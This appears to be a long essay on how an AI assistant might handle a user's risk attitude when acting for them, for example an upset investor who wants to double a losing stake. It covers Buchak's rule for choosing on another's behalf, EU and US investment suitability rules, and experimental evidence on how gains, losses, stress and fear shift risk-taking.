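3. If you use the most cautious reasonable attitude, no reasonable person can complain that you took too much risk.
4. If you know that the person would have accepted the risk, you have a different justification, which is that the risk was worth it to them.

The rule treats risk attitudes differently from tastes. If you are buying ice cream for an acquaintance and know only that most people prefer chocolate, Buchak thinks this could reasonably sway you. But if most people would take a risk and a sizeable minority would not, you should still refuse it on a stranger's behalf. Data about the average customer would therefore not be enough to justify an assistant taking a risk for a new user. If the user has never said how they feel about tight flight connections, the assistant should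 book a longer connection, within reason.

### Objections to cautious defaults

The second premise is the most open to dispute. The acquaintance with a spasm can also complain, because the ice left him in moderate pain when heat would have cured him. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* does not find a sufficient explanation for why his complaint should count for less than that of someone hurt by the heat. Buchak replies that both complaints need an answer, but that "it might have been a spasm" sounds irresponsible when said to a person in intense pain. That judgement is plausible for the shoulder but seems less compelling for an investment, where an overcautious choice can leave someone poor in old age.

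Buchak has more recently suggested that choosing under risk for another person is like dividing benefits fairly among that person's possible future selves, with special concern for the worst off. Thoma questions this view too, because if fairness among possible selves justifies caution, it is unclear why fairness should stop mattering when we learn that the person is happy to take risks.

Caution can also be the wrong default for people in desperate situations. According to Thoma, Hecht argues that a gamble on someone's behalf can be permissible if it offers them a chance of a minimally decent life that they would otherwise lack. For example, a user who has $600 and will lose their home unless they find $1,000 by Friday can't save it by keeping the $600 safe. Jonker, by contrast, thinks that vulnerability gives us especially strong reasons to be cautious when we don't know someone's attitude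 to risk. The disagreement may depend on whether the person still has something essential to lose.

Other critics object to Buchak's use of the rule to argue that a just society gives extra weight to the interests of the worse off. Her argument asks what people would choose if they didn't know who they would be. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, calls its assumptions untenable, and *Rank-weighted utilitarianism and the veil of ignorance* (2020) argues that her approach can recommend choices that go against the unanimous preferences of rational people. These are serious problems for a theory of justice, but they do not show that an assistant should take more risks for a single user it knows nothing about.

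### A user whose attitude is known but keeps changing

The investor is not a stranger, so it is unclear which half of Buchak's rule applies. Buchak leaves open whether we need to know someone's attitude to risk in general, in the relevant area of life, or in the choice at hand. She also leaves open whether it is enough to know that they would accept a risk, or whether they must consent to it. If the investor is normally cautious and their general attitude is what counts, the assistant should sell. It should buy if what counts is their attitude to this particular trade or their consent to it.

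A developer might treat a changeable risk attitude as partly unknown, and have the assistant use the most cautious attitude the user has recently shown. Suppose the investor has the risk function r(p) = p² when calm and r(p) = √p when upset. Doubling is worth −$500 under the first and $414 under the second, so the assistant would use the first and sell. But like any rule that favours the safer instruction, this policy would also make the assistant obey the second user's frightened order to sell everything.

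It may not even be clear which choice is the cautious one. Selling the shares protects the second user against a bad month, but it may increase the risk of a small pension. Buchak's rule doesn't determine which period to consider, and the choice of period could reverse the recommendation.

The demand for justification is also a reason not to refuse a clear order. If the assistant doubles the stake and the price falls, it can answer a complaint by saying that the investor knew the odds and asked for the trade, whereas if it refuses and the price rises, it can only say that the investor felt differently last month. Buchak's rule is therefore most useful where the user has given no instruction. Buchak (2026) has since proposed a more general framework that covers both known and unknown attitudes and can be specified in several ways, so the 2017 rule may not be her final view.

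### Representatives and tools

The right standard may also depend on the assistant's job. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish an assistant that acts as the user's representative from one that serves as a tool. A representative acts in the user's place, as a lawyer or a personal assistant does, and so has a special duty to act as the user would. A tool only has to bring about a good result. Clatterbuck and colleagues group doctors and travel agents with tools, since we do not take their actions to express their clients' views.

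Suppose an assistant negotiates the price of a used car by email under the user's name. If the user is cautious and the assistant bluffs until the seller walks away, it has misrepresented the user, even if bluffing gets better prices on average. Clatterbuck and colleagues think deference to the user's risk attitude is the most plausible standard here. They are less sure that deference is right when the assistant is a tool. On that model, the developer would set the assistant's risk attitude, or tightly limit the range of settings, to get good results.

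Some professions already have such limits. Doctors do not have to order every possible test for an anxious patient, or perform a dangerous operation because a patient likes to take chances. A financial adviser can't stop a client from putting all their savings into cryptocurrency, but doesn't have to help. A self-driving car should not weave through traffic at 30 miles an hour over the limit just because its owner drives that way. The car differs from the investment, though, because reckless driving endangers other people, while the investor risks only their own money.

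The same assistant can act as the investor's representative when it writes to the broker in their name, and more like a tool when it picks a fund for their savings. The order to double could fit either description. Passing on an instruction is a representative's task, but the investor presumably also wants the assistant to help them end up with more money. The distinction explains why different tasks may call for different standards, but some tasks don't fit clearly into either category.

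### The norms of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) go further in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, arguing that AI systems should not be aligned with a person's preferences at all. Preferences change over time and differ between contexts, so it is unclear what it would mean to align an assistant with someone whose preferences conflict. They propose that AI systems should follow the norms appropriate to their social role. A system with a narrow task would follow the norms of that task. A general-purpose assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant, which everyone with a stake in the matter would help to negotiate.

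One advantage of this approach for the investor's case is that the assistant wouldn't have to discover which of the investor's preferences is the real one. We often judge human assistants this way, expecting a good one to mention the earlier plan, keep the client's affairs private and not profit from the client's confusion, whatever the client wants that afternoon. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also deny that rational agents must conform to expected utility theory, so they would have little reason to correct the investor's choices the way the debiasing method does.

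People disagree about what a good assistant would do. Some would say it carries out a lawful order once the client understands the risk, while others would say it does not help an upset client double a losing bet. If the negotiated norm is to obey, the assistant is back to following the client's choice in the moment. If the norm is to protect the client, other people have decided how much risk the client may take with the assistant's help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that such standards are contested, which is why they want the people affected to agree on them. Financial regulation gives an idea of what such an agreement might look like.

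### Suitability rules for investment advice

In the EU, the MiFID II directive has governed investment advice since 2018. Before recommending an investment, a firm must find out about the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation (including ability to bear losses), and investment objectives (including risk tolerance). The recommendation has to suit the client on all of these points. If the firm can't get the information, it must not make a recommendation. The same test applies when a firm manages a client's portfolio and makes the trades itself.

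A client may be willing to take a risk but unable to bear the loss. Suppose two clients each hold $9,000 of shares and are equally keen to buy another $9,000 worth. One has $150,000 in savings. The other has only $9,000 besides the shares, and needs it for rent. Under the EU rules, the trade is unsuitable for the second client, however much they like risk. An adviser who went by enthusiasm alone would give both clients the same advice. This part of the EU standard depends on the client's finances rather than their mood, so a $1,000 loss affects it only by making the client $1,000 poorer.

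In the US, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest has applied since 2020 to brokers who make recommendations to retail customers. A broker must have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation is in the customer's best interest, given their investment profile, which includes age, other investments, financial situation and needs, time horizon, need for ready cash and risk tolerance. The rule does not list the ability to bear losses separately, but much of this information helps a broker judge it. Brokers must also consider whether a series of recommended trades is excessive, even if each trade looks reasonable alone. A broker who advised a customer to buy, sell and buy again within an hour would have trouble meeting that requirement.

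Both systems mainly restrict what the professional may recommend, and leave a client who insists on something else free to do it. When the US regulator proposed its rule, it explained that brokers would not have to refuse orders that went against their recommendations. An EU firm can generally carry out such an order as a separate service, without advice. For complex products, it must first check whether the client has enough knowledge and experience, and warn them if they don't. The client can still ask to go ahead, and the firm then decides whether to accept. For ordinary listed shares bought on the client's own initiative, the firm can skip the check if it tells the client it is doing so.

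A broker in either system could therefore double the investor's stake while thinking it a bad idea. For an AI assistant, this precedent would support strict limits on the risks it suggests or takes on its own initiative, and much looser limits on carrying out the user's orders. Advice and orders may be hard to separate in a conversation. If the investor asks whether to double the stake and the assistant encourages them, the order that follows results partly from its advice. Under EU law, a firm's duty to assess suitability is not reduced when software gives the advice.

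The rules still rely on the client's own account of their risk tolerance, which can change after a morning of losses. Guidelines from the European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets regulator, address this in part. They discourage firms from just asking clients to rate their own tolerance, and suggest questions with concrete figures, such as how the client would react if the portfolio lost a certain percentage. They also suggest, as good practice, that firms check whether a client's profile has changed too often or only days before a recommended investment. This is partly because a salesperson may have encouraged the change to make a product look suitable, but the check would also flag an investor whose stated appetite for risk rose sharply on the day of a loss.

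## How far risk attitudes move with gains, losses, stress and emotion

A rule that flags investors whose appetite for risk jumps on the day of a loss is useful only if losses change people's appetite for risk. The examples so far have assumed large changes, such as a swing of more than $900 in how an investor values a bet of $1,000. Economists and psychologists have looked for such swings in laboratories, at racetracks and in bank records. The average changes they found are mostly small, and some shrank or disappeared when other researchers repeated the experiment. Both losses and stress raised people's appetite for risk in some studies and lowered it in others.

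To compare studies that used different tasks, researchers divide the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals within a group differ. They usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. If winning a bet had an effect of 0.2 on risk-taking, a random winner would take more risk than a random non-winner about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if winning had no effect.

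### What prospect theory predicts

As in the opening example, a change of reference point alone can make people more or less willing to gamble. In the 1992 version of prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman valued a gain of x dollars at x^0.88 and a loss of x dollars at −2.25 × x^0.88. Suppose someone has just lost $1,000 and can either stop or flip a coin to win or lose another $1,000. If they have not accepted the loss, they still measure outcomes from where they began, so stopping is worth −2.25 × 1,000^0.88 = −982. The flip leads to either no loss or a loss of $2,000. Without probability weighting, the flip is worth 0.5 × (−2.25 × 2,000^0.88) = −904, so they gamble.

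Once they accept the loss, they measure gains and losses from what they have now. Stopping is worth 0 and the flip is worth 0.5 × 437 − 0.5 × 982 = −273, so they refuse the flip. The same calculation applies to someone who has just won $1,000 and does not yet think of it as their own.

| Situation | Value of stopping | Value of the flip | The flip compared with stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 down, loss not accepted | −982 | −904 | $90 better |
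| Earlier result accepted | 0 | −273 | $233 worse |
| $1,000 up, gain not yet their own | 437 | 402 | $90 worse |

The last column converts the values back into dollars. For example, someone who has not accepted the loss finds the flip as bad as a sure loss of $910, which is $90 better than stopping. People should be most cautious when they have no unsettled gain or loss. An unsettled gain makes them less cautious because they can lose only their winnings on the flip.

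Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber (2020), in *Closing a mental account*, reach a similar conclusion with a simpler model. It assumes that people keep a mental account for a run of bets and weigh losses from their winnings the same as gains. Only losses beyond the winnings count more. If those losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, someone who is $1,000 up values a $1,000 coin flip at 0, compared with −625 for someone starting afresh. They would still value a $2,000 flip at −625, because it puts $1,000 of their own money at risk. The model therefore predicts that people will be willing to bet their winnings but no more. In an experiment by Merkle and colleagues, 12 people had winnings smaller than the maximum bet, and 11 of them bet no more than they had won.

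### Gambling with winnings

In *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even* (1990), Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson reported experiments with real money in which people took more risk after a gain, much as a gambler may bet more freely with the casino's money than with their own. They called this the house money effect. After a loss, people were especially drawn to bets that gave them a chance to win back what they had lost, which is known as the break-even effect.

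The size of the house money effect varies across later studies. Dan (2025), in *The role of mental accounting in risk-taking and spending*, pooled 36 studies of people who received unexpected or unearned money. In studies that measured an amount, such as the size of a bet or a purchase, the average effect was 0.37. It was 0.43 in laboratory experiments and 0.17 in field experiments, where it was not statistically significant. The effect was 0.50 among students and 0.14 among the general public. It also fell from 0.64 in studies published before 2009 to 0.18 in those published after 2020.

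Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, as we would expect if small studies that found no effect tended to go unpublished. When Dan corrected for this, the effect fell to about 0.07 (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.25). Such corrections are rough when studies differ as much as these do, and another of Dan's tests suggested the effect is not zero. The evidence was more consistent in studies of choices between two options. People with a windfall were about 1.3 times as likely to choose the risky or expensive option, though only 1.14 times as likely in laboratory experiments.

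The source of the money may matter too. *Windfall Gains and House Money* distinguishes windfalls (easily acquired money, such as a fee for showing up to an experiment) from winnings in a risky activity. Windfalls consistently made people more willing to take risks. Winnings had this effect much less often, and seemingly only when the bets were lopsided or people played many rounds. On this evidence, a user is more likely to become bolder after an unexpected tax refund than after a good week in the market.

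Studies of people who gamble or trade with their own money have produced conflicting results on how gains affect later risk taking. *How Do Prior Gains and Losses Affect Subsequent Risk Taking?* found that people betting on horses took more risk after gains and mostly bet what they had won. Merkle and colleagues cite one study in which futures traders who had made money in the morning took less risk in the afternoon, and another, in a similar market, that found the opposite.

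### Paper losses and realized losses

Some studies find that people take more risk after a loss, while others find that they take less. Imas (2016), in *The Realization Effect*, suggested that the direction depends on whether the loss is still on paper. The investor has a paper loss while the price is down and they have not sold the shares. The loss is realized when money moves between accounts, as it does in a sale. If people accept a loss when they realize it, they move from the first row of the table to the second and should become more cautious.

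Imas tested this by having people bet on four rolls of a die. Merkle and colleagues repeated the experiment with 203 people. Each person received an envelope with €8 and could bet up to €2 on each roll. If their number came up, they won seven times their stake, and otherwise they lost it. After the third roll, some of those who were behind had to take the money they had lost out of the envelope and hand it back. The others only saw their total on a screen.

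| Change in the last bet after three losses | Imas | Merkle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Loss still on paper | up 23 cents | up 4 cents |
| Loss handed over | down 15 cents | down 12 cents |
| Difference | 38 cents | 16 cents |

The difference in the replication was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), and people with paper losses hardly raised their bets. Combining the two experiments gives a clearly significant difference of 24 cents, but that result depends partly on the original data. Merkle and colleagues also found that people bet 22 cents less after collecting a gain than after seeing a similar gain on a screen. Imas's data showed the same pattern among 24 people who were ahead.

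In two further experiments, Merkle and colleagues changed the odds. One gave 95 people an even chance of losing their stake or getting back 2.33 times as much. The other gave 209 people a five-in-six chance of getting back 1.4 times their stake. Whether people had realized their gains or losses made no significant difference in either experiment. These results raise doubts about the worked example, which uses an even coin flip, and about the investor example, in which the share is about as likely to rise as to fall.

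However, only 37 people in the even-odds experiment were behind after three rounds, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Among the 22 of them with paper losses, those who could still get back to even raised their last bet by 11 cents on average, while those who could no longer do so cut theirs by 38 cents. That difference fits the break-even effect but was not statistically significant. Wanting to break even also need not lead to bigger bets, because someone who is $10 down can recover by risking either $10 at even odds or $2 at five to one.

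In a large experiment that the economist Kirby Nielsen reports in *Dynamic risk preferences under realized and paper outcomes* (2019), most people chose bets with a good chance of a small gain and a small chance of a larger loss. They took more risk after gains and less after losses, and it made little difference whether those gains and losses were realized or only on paper.

*Fully Closed Individual Responses to Realized Gains and Losses* studied what people did with real savings when their mutual funds closed and paid them out. Investors who had made a gain put 83% of the money back into the market, while those who had made a loss put back only 40%. The investors didn't choose when to sell, so the difference cannot come from cautious people deciding to sell at a loss. The paper also argues that taxes, rebalancing and rational learning do not explain the difference.

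The finding that people become more cautious after a realized loss is therefore fairly secure, since most of these studies support it and the horse bettors also played safe after losing. The evidence that people take more risk after a paper loss is weaker. The best of it comes from the currency traders described earlier, who tended to move their loss limits further away as a position lost money. The upset investor has a paper loss, so they could plausibly want to double their position, but we should not expect most people to want this. If the assistant carried out the plan and sold, the paper loss would become a realized one, which might itself reduce the investor's wish to buy more.

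### Stress

Researchers can study stress without making anyone lose money, often by using the Trier Social Stress Test, in which people give a speech in a mock job interview and then do mental arithmetic in front of an unresponsive panel. In 2016 Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand pooled 32 data sets, with 1,829 participants, that compared stressed and unstressed people. Stress slightly increased risk-taking and reward-seeking, with an effect size of 0.17. But the effect size was 0.26 in tasks where taking risks was a losing strategy and 0.01 in the others. It is therefore unclear whether stress made people like risk more or made them worse at the tasks.

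Mistakes can look like a change in risk attitude. Suppose a test contains 20 choices between a safe and a risky option, and a cautious person prefers the safe option in 16 of them. If they pick the wrong option 10% of the time, they will choose safely 16 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.1 = 14.8 times on average and appear bolder than they are. A bold person who prefers the safe option in only four choices will choose it 4 × 0.9 + 16 × 0.1 = 5.2 times on average and appear more cautious. Random errors therefore move scores towards the middle. Since most people are cautious in these tests, stress could make a group appear bolder just by causing more errors.

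Parslow and Rose (2022), in *Stress and risk*, set out to separate stress's effect on risk-taking from its effect on errors. They reviewed 16 earlier experiments with similar methods. In at least one group or type of choice, eight had found more risk-taking under stress, six had found more caution, and 15 had found no significant effect. None had properly accounted for errors. Parslow and Rose then preregistered their predictions that stress would increase both risk-taking and errors.

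Half of Parslow and Rose's 194 participants went through the stress test. Each participant made 20 choices between two coin flips. In one set, the safer flip always paid 30 or 50 tokens, and the riskier one paid either 5 tokens or a larger prize, from 60 to 220. Someone who takes the riskier flip when the prize is 100 should also take it at 110, so switching back to the safer flip at a higher prize counted as an error.

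Neither prediction held. The stressed group chose the safer flip 13.16 times on average, compared with 12.67 for the other group, and switched back slightly less often, 1.63 times compared with 1.99. Neither difference was significant, and statistical models that allowed for miscalculations and careless slips gave the same result. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of stress, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from about half a safe choice fewer to nearly one and a half more. Stress is therefore unlikely to increase risk-taking by much, at least among students playing for small sums.

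There are some reasons for caution about this result. Only about 53% of participants showed the expected rise in cortisol, a stress hormone, compared with 70% to 80% in earlier studies. Stressed women also made more safe choices than women in the other group (p = 0.038), but Parslow and Rose had not planned that comparison and could not clearly confirm it with their statistical models.

The timing of the choice may also matter. The body's first response to stress begins at once and releases chemicals related to adrenaline, while cortisol peaks about 20 to 40 minutes after the stress starts (Mulay, Doehring and colleagues, 2025, *Making decisions immediately post-stress*). Parslow and Rose tested people about 35 minutes after the stress started, so their result gives little evidence about choices made in the first few minutes.

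*Acute stress alters individual risk taking in a time-dependent manner* (Bendahan and colleagues, 2017), the largest of the 16 earlier studies, tested 352 people at different times. Stressed people were less cautious immediately after the stress than they were 45 minutes after it began. But a study of 40 people listed by Parslow and Rose found more caution after 5 and 18 minutes and more risk-taking after 28. The findings disagree too much for us to predict whether a user who has just had a stressful meeting will be bolder or more careful than usual.

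Hormone levels are not a much better guide to risk-taking. *Unpacking the link between hormonal fluctuations and risk-taking* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) pooled 98 studies and found no association between cortisol and risk-taking (effect −0.04, 95% interval −0.17 to 0.09). People with more testosterone or estradiol, a form of oestrogen, took slightly more risk, with effects of 0.22 and 0.20. Some of these studies compared people with naturally different hormone levels, a comparison that cannot show that someone's risk attitude changes when their hormone level does.

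Reducing stress may not change risk-taking either. In *How virtual urban green spaces influence stress and risk-taking*, Dorri Sedeh, Kosonogov and colleagues (2026) repeatedly threatened 66 people with a mild electric shock and then showed them virtual-reality videos. Participants reported less stress after a video of a walk in a park than after one of a walk beside a motorway or a control video with nothing to see. They also played a game in which each pump of a virtual balloon earns money but may burst the balloon, and the video they had watched made no difference to how much risk they took.

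### Fear, anger and the 2008 crisis

Stress can involve different emotions, which may have opposite effects on risk-taking. In *Fear, Anger, and Risk* (2001), the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner argued that fear comes with a sense of uncertainty and lack of control, while anger comes with a sense of certainty and control. In their studies, fearful people judged risks pessimistically and preferred safer options. Angry people, like happy people, were more optimistic and more willing to take risks. If Lerner and Keltner are right, knowing that the investor is upset is not enough to predict what they will do, because anger might make them want to double and fear might make them want to sell.

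Later research supports the claim about fear. Across 68 samples with 9,544 participants, more fear or anxiety went with less risk-taking and higher estimates of risk, with an average correlation of 0.22. That equals an effect of about 0.45 on the earlier scale, one of the larger effects in this field. But results varied widely between studies. Some studies deliberately frightened people and others compared anxious people with calmer ones, so part of the correlation reflects lasting differences between people.

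The figure also combines changes in belief with changes in risk attitude, which an assistant would need to distinguish. A frightened person may think that a loss has become more likely, or may become less willing to accept the same chance of a loss.

In *Time Varying Risk Aversion*, the economists Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales compared surveys of an Italian bank's clients from before and after the 2008 financial crisis. The clients became substantially more risk-averse, both in how they described themselves and in the guaranteed sum they considered as good as a gamble. Guiso and colleagues considered standard explanations, such as a loss of wealth, and proposed that fear might be the cause.

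To see whether fear alone could have such an effect, the researchers showed some people a scene from a horror film. On average, those people valued a gamble 27% less than people who had not seen the scene. For example, a gamble that would otherwise have been worth a certain €40 to someone would be worth about €29 after the scene. A horror film contains no information about a gamble's odds, so this looks like a change in attitude rather than belief. The experiment shows that fear can make people more cautious, but not that fear caused the change among the bank's clients.

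The clients answered the second survey in 2009, so their caution was more than a passing mood. If fear caused it, they might have given the same answers after a good night's sleep and careful thought. A crisis could then change both momentary and reflective preferences, and the earlier answers would show only what the clients used to want.

### How well risk attitudes persist

These changes would matter less if people mostly kept their risk attitudes over the years, and there is good evidence that they do, at least when people describe themselves. In 2017 the psychologist Renato Frey and colleagues gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking. These included questions about how willing people were to take risks, questions about how often they did risky things such as smoking, and tasks in which they chose between gambles or played games for money. Frey and colleagues extracted a general risk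 preference from the self-descriptions, which also predicted the risky activities people reported. This preference was highly stable among 109 people who took the tests again six months later.

People's results on the gambles and games correlated only weakly with how they described themselves. Alexandra Bagaïni and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025 when they combined data on 358 measures from 579,114 respondents. Self-descriptions and reports of risky activities were more stable over time than choices in gambles and games, although stability also varied with age and the kind of risk. The measures agreed so little with one another that the researchers questioned whether they measure the same thing.

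Age seems to make little difference to average risk preference. *Aging and Economic Preferences* combined 193 results on 39,832 people and found a correlation of −0.02 between age and risk preference. This does not show that individuals stay the same, because the correlation could also be near zero if half of a group became bolder with age and the other half more cautious.

### Lasting trait, passing state or measurement error

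A person's score on a risk-taking test reflects a lasting trait, their state at the time, and random error. Repeating the test can separate the three. If people take it twice within an hour, their trait and state should be nearly the same both times, so any difference is mostly error. If they take it again six months later, only the trait should carry over. Suppose scores correlate at 0.7 after an hour and at 0.5 after six months. Then about 50% of the variation between people comes from the trait, 20% from the state and 30% from error.

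Those figures are only an illustration, and the real shares depend on the measure. For self-descriptions, the high stability over six months implies that most of the variation reflects a lasting trait. For a single gamble or game, the lasting share is smaller, partly because of error. Even with simple coin flips, participants in Parslow and Rose's experiment switched back to the safer option nearly twice on average, when they should never have done so.

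Averaging many answers removes much of the random error. If 30% of the variation in single answers comes from a lasting trait and 70% from random error, the trait accounts for 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.07) = 81% of the variation in the average of ten answers. This may help explain why the general preference that Frey and colleagues extracted from many questions was so stable. But averaging cannot make the results of two tests agree if one measures how people see themselves and the other measures how they play a particular game.

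We can use the experiments on gains, stress and fear to estimate roughly how much passing states contribute to variation in risk attitudes. To do this, we convert each average effect into the share of variation it would explain if half the people were in that state and half were not.

| State | Average effect on risk-taking | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall, before correction for missing studies | 0.37 | 3.3% |
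| Windfall, after correction | 0.07 | 0.1% |
| Stress, in Starcke and Brand's analysis | 0.17 | 0.7% |
| Fear or anxiety | −0.45 | 4.8% |

On average, each of these states explains only a small part of why some people take more risk than others. The figure for fear is probably too high for passing fear, because it includes people who are always anxious.

An average can hide changes in opposite directions. Suppose stress made half of people bolder by half a standard deviation and the other half more cautious by the same amount. The average effect would be zero, but stress would account for a fifth of the variation among stressed people, and their scores would be about 12% more spread out than unstressed people's. In Parslow and Rose's experiment, stressed people's scores were only 2% more spread out. This is weak evidence against large hidden changes, because a group of 97 people does not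 give a precise estimate of the spread.

The states in most of these experiments were also mild. Nobody in the die-rolling experiments could lose more than €8, and that was money they had just been given. But some changes can be large, such as the 27% fall after the horror film and the gap between 83% and 40% after the fund closures. In both cases people became more cautious, so the evidence is better for treating the second user's panicked wish to sell as a temporary change than for treating the first user's wish to double that way.

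## Whether a shifted choice is a preference or a mistake

When someone becomes more or less willing to take risks, an assistant needs to know what changed before it decides whether to follow the new choice. At least four things could have changed.

A user's choice may shift because their circumstances have changed. Suppose someone with the utility function u(x) = √x over total wealth can flip a coin to win $1,100 or lose $1,000. If they have $10,000, the flip is as good as a certain gain of $22.50, so they accept. If they have only $5,000, it is as bad as a certain loss of about $5, so they refuse. Their utility curve is the same in both cases, and they are right to risk less when they are poorer. This can't explain the upset investor's order, though, because with a curve like this one, losing $1,000 would make the investor slightly more cautious, not bolder.

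The user's tastes may have changed. Someone who has held shares through several bad years may no longer be bothered by falling prices, and move more of their savings into shares even though their income, needs and opinion of the market are the same.

The user may have misunderstood the options. *Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake* (Rabin and Bazerman, 2019) describes an experiment in which students could play a series of 150 favourable gambles. The series would earn them $6 on average, with a 1-in-300 chance of losing any money, but the students' average estimate of that chance was 1 in 4. Only 49% accepted, compared with 90% when students saw a picture of the possible results.

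Finally, the choice may be noisy. A user might agree on Monday to pay $40 extra for a refundable ticket and refuse an identical offer on Tuesday, for no reason they could give. Perhaps they like the two options almost equally, or they weren't paying attention.

Whether each explanation gives an assistant a reason to depart from the present choice depends on the standard it follows:

| What happened | Present choice | Reflective preference | Prior plan | Outside standard |
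|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circumstances changed | No | Only if the order fits them badly | Only if the plan allowed for the change | Only if the order fits them badly |
| Tastes changed | No | Only if the new taste would not survive calm thought | Only if the change is brief | Only if the new risk is outside the permitted range |
| Options misunderstood | Correct the facts, then obey | Yes | Yes, unless the plan rested on the same error | Yes |
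| Choice was noisy | Only to confirm the order | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the order breaks the standard |

An order to sell at 10% down allows for a fall in the price, but not for the investor losing their job. A developer who adopts an outside standard may also not care which explanation is correct. The debiasing method, for example, removes loss aversion whether it is a lasting taste or a passing one. All four standards let the assistant respond to a misunderstanding, but they disagree most about changes in taste. It therefore matters a great deal whether an assistant can tell a misunderstanding from a change in taste.

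### Showing people their own inconsistencies

One way to find out is to show people their conflicting choices and let them decide whether they made a mistake. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, did this with 596 Cornell students, who made imaginary investments for retirement.

In one version, a student chose at age 35 between a safe investment that would provide $100,000 a year to spend in retirement and a risky one that was equally likely to go well or badly. The student would choose again at 50. If the risky investment had gone well, they could take $150,000 a year for certain or an even chance of $225,000 or $108,000. If it had gone badly, they could take $72,000 for certain or an even chance of $108,000 or $52,000.

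The researchers presented the same plans in seven formats. A plan to take the risk every time could appear as a series of coin flips, or as a single gamble with a 25% chance of $225,000, a 50% chance of $108,000 and a 25% chance of $52,000. These descriptions are equivalent, so expected utility theory requires the same choice in both, but at first students' choices differed between the two formats 26.1% of the time. Some students also made intransitive choices, preferring plan A to plan B, B to C, and C to A.

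The researchers then showed students each pair of their conflicting choices on one screen and asked whether it made sense to choose differently in the two situations. Students could keep both choices, change one, or change both. If their choices were intransitive, they could rank the plans or decline to. The researchers also asked about some pairs that were already consistent, to see how often students would change an answer just because they were asked about it.

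Two to four weeks later, 237 students returned and repeated the procedure. By the end, their inconsistencies had fallen from 22.4% of the possible number to 8.4%, and their intransitive choices from 38.1% to 5.3%. They revised 46.0% of the inconsistent pairs but only 1.9% of the consistent ones. Infante and colleagues had objected that inconsistency alone does not show which choice is the mistake, but in this study the students decided that themselves.

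But it is less clear that the students were uncovering preferences they already had. When they explained why they had revised a choice, they said 45.7% of the time that they had made a mistake, and 38.4% of the time that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues take the second answer to mean that the students now understood their preferences better. It could equally mean that the questions had created new preferences, as Kanwal and Tran would suspect.

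The students' final choices also varied between sessions. Their first choices matched across the two sessions 68.1% of the time, and their final choices matched 72.2% of the time. Most students faced different sums of money in the second session, but even among those who faced the same sums, only 72.5% of first choices and 77.7% of final choices matched. More than a fifth of this group's final choices therefore changed within a month, so an assistant asking for these students' reflective preferences would sometimes have got a different answer depending on when it asked.

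The students chose the riskier options slightly more often as they reconsidered, but Benjamin and colleagues attribute this to fewer errors. In their statistical model, average risk aversion did not change significantly, while the variance of the random error in students' choices fell by about 70%. As in the stress experiments, random errors pull scores towards the middle, so people who mostly prefer the risky option choose it more often when they make fewer errors. The students were unusually tolerant of risk to begin with, so older people might respond differently. Still, the result gives an assistant no reason to assume that a user who thinks again will become more cautious.

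After reflection, students were no more likely to follow one requirement of expected utility theory, that the choice at 50 should not depend on whether they had earlier turned down the safe investment. They broke this rule in 13.9% of possible cases at the start and 14.2% at the end. The investor's plans for $9,000 of shares similarly depend on having once had $10,000. If some people still let past alternatives affect their choices after reflection, an assistant can't treat the investor's reference point as an obvious error. But the parallel is loose, because none of the students had lost anything, and turning down the safe investment made about as many of them more cautious as it made bolder.

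### Pressure to agree and imaginary money

The students may have revised their choices partly to please the researchers. Benjamin and colleagues tried to prevent this by offering options such as changing both choices, so that consistency would not look like the only acceptable answer. Students said they had chosen what they thought the researchers wanted only about 1% of the time when they revised an inconsistent pair and 3% of the time when they did not.

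Students left nearly all the consistent pairs unchanged, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because nothing on those screens suggested an error. On the screens for inconsistent pairs, students read that they had chosen one option in one question "but" the other option in another. The researchers later recommended replacing "but" with "and". The options also kept the same letters across formats, which may have hinted that the choices should match.

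People also become somewhat more consistent in experiments that give no such hints. In a study by Zachary Breig and Paul Feldman that Benjamin and colleagues review, people could revise some of their 25 risky choices without being told that anything was wrong with those choices. An index of consistency with expected utility theory, on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.676 to 0.761. So social pressure is unlikely to explain the whole effect, though it may explain a good part.

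The use of imaginary money raises a separate problem. Each student received $40.25 per session whatever they chose, so they lost no money by giving up an answer. A 21-year-old thinking about income after 65 may not care much about either option. Benjamin and colleagues wanted to study stakes as large as a retirement income, and point out that choices over small real sums mainly reveal loss aversion. But Holt and Laury found that people took more risk with imaginary money than with real money. An investor who has just lost $1,000 may also defend an order more stubbornly than these students defended their answers.

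Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck used real money, though only small sums, in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). They presented the axioms of expected utility theory as rules that could choose between gambles on a participant's behalf. Benjamin and colleagues give the results from a 2020 draft. Participants selected these rules about 85% of the time, but selected rules that did the opposite only about 10% of the time. They then learned where their own earlier choices broke the rules they had selected:

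| Response to the conflict | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Revised the choice | 47% |
| Gave up the rule | 13% |
| Did both | 3% |
| Left the conflict in place | 37% |

The share who revised the choice is close to the 46.0% in the retirement experiment, though the stakes and methods differed. But participants were less willing to revise choices that broke the independence axiom, which Allais's puzzle challenges. Under this axiom, if you prefer one gamble to another, you should still prefer it when both are mixed in the same way with a third. Participants who had selected this rule revised a conflicting choice only 34% of the time.

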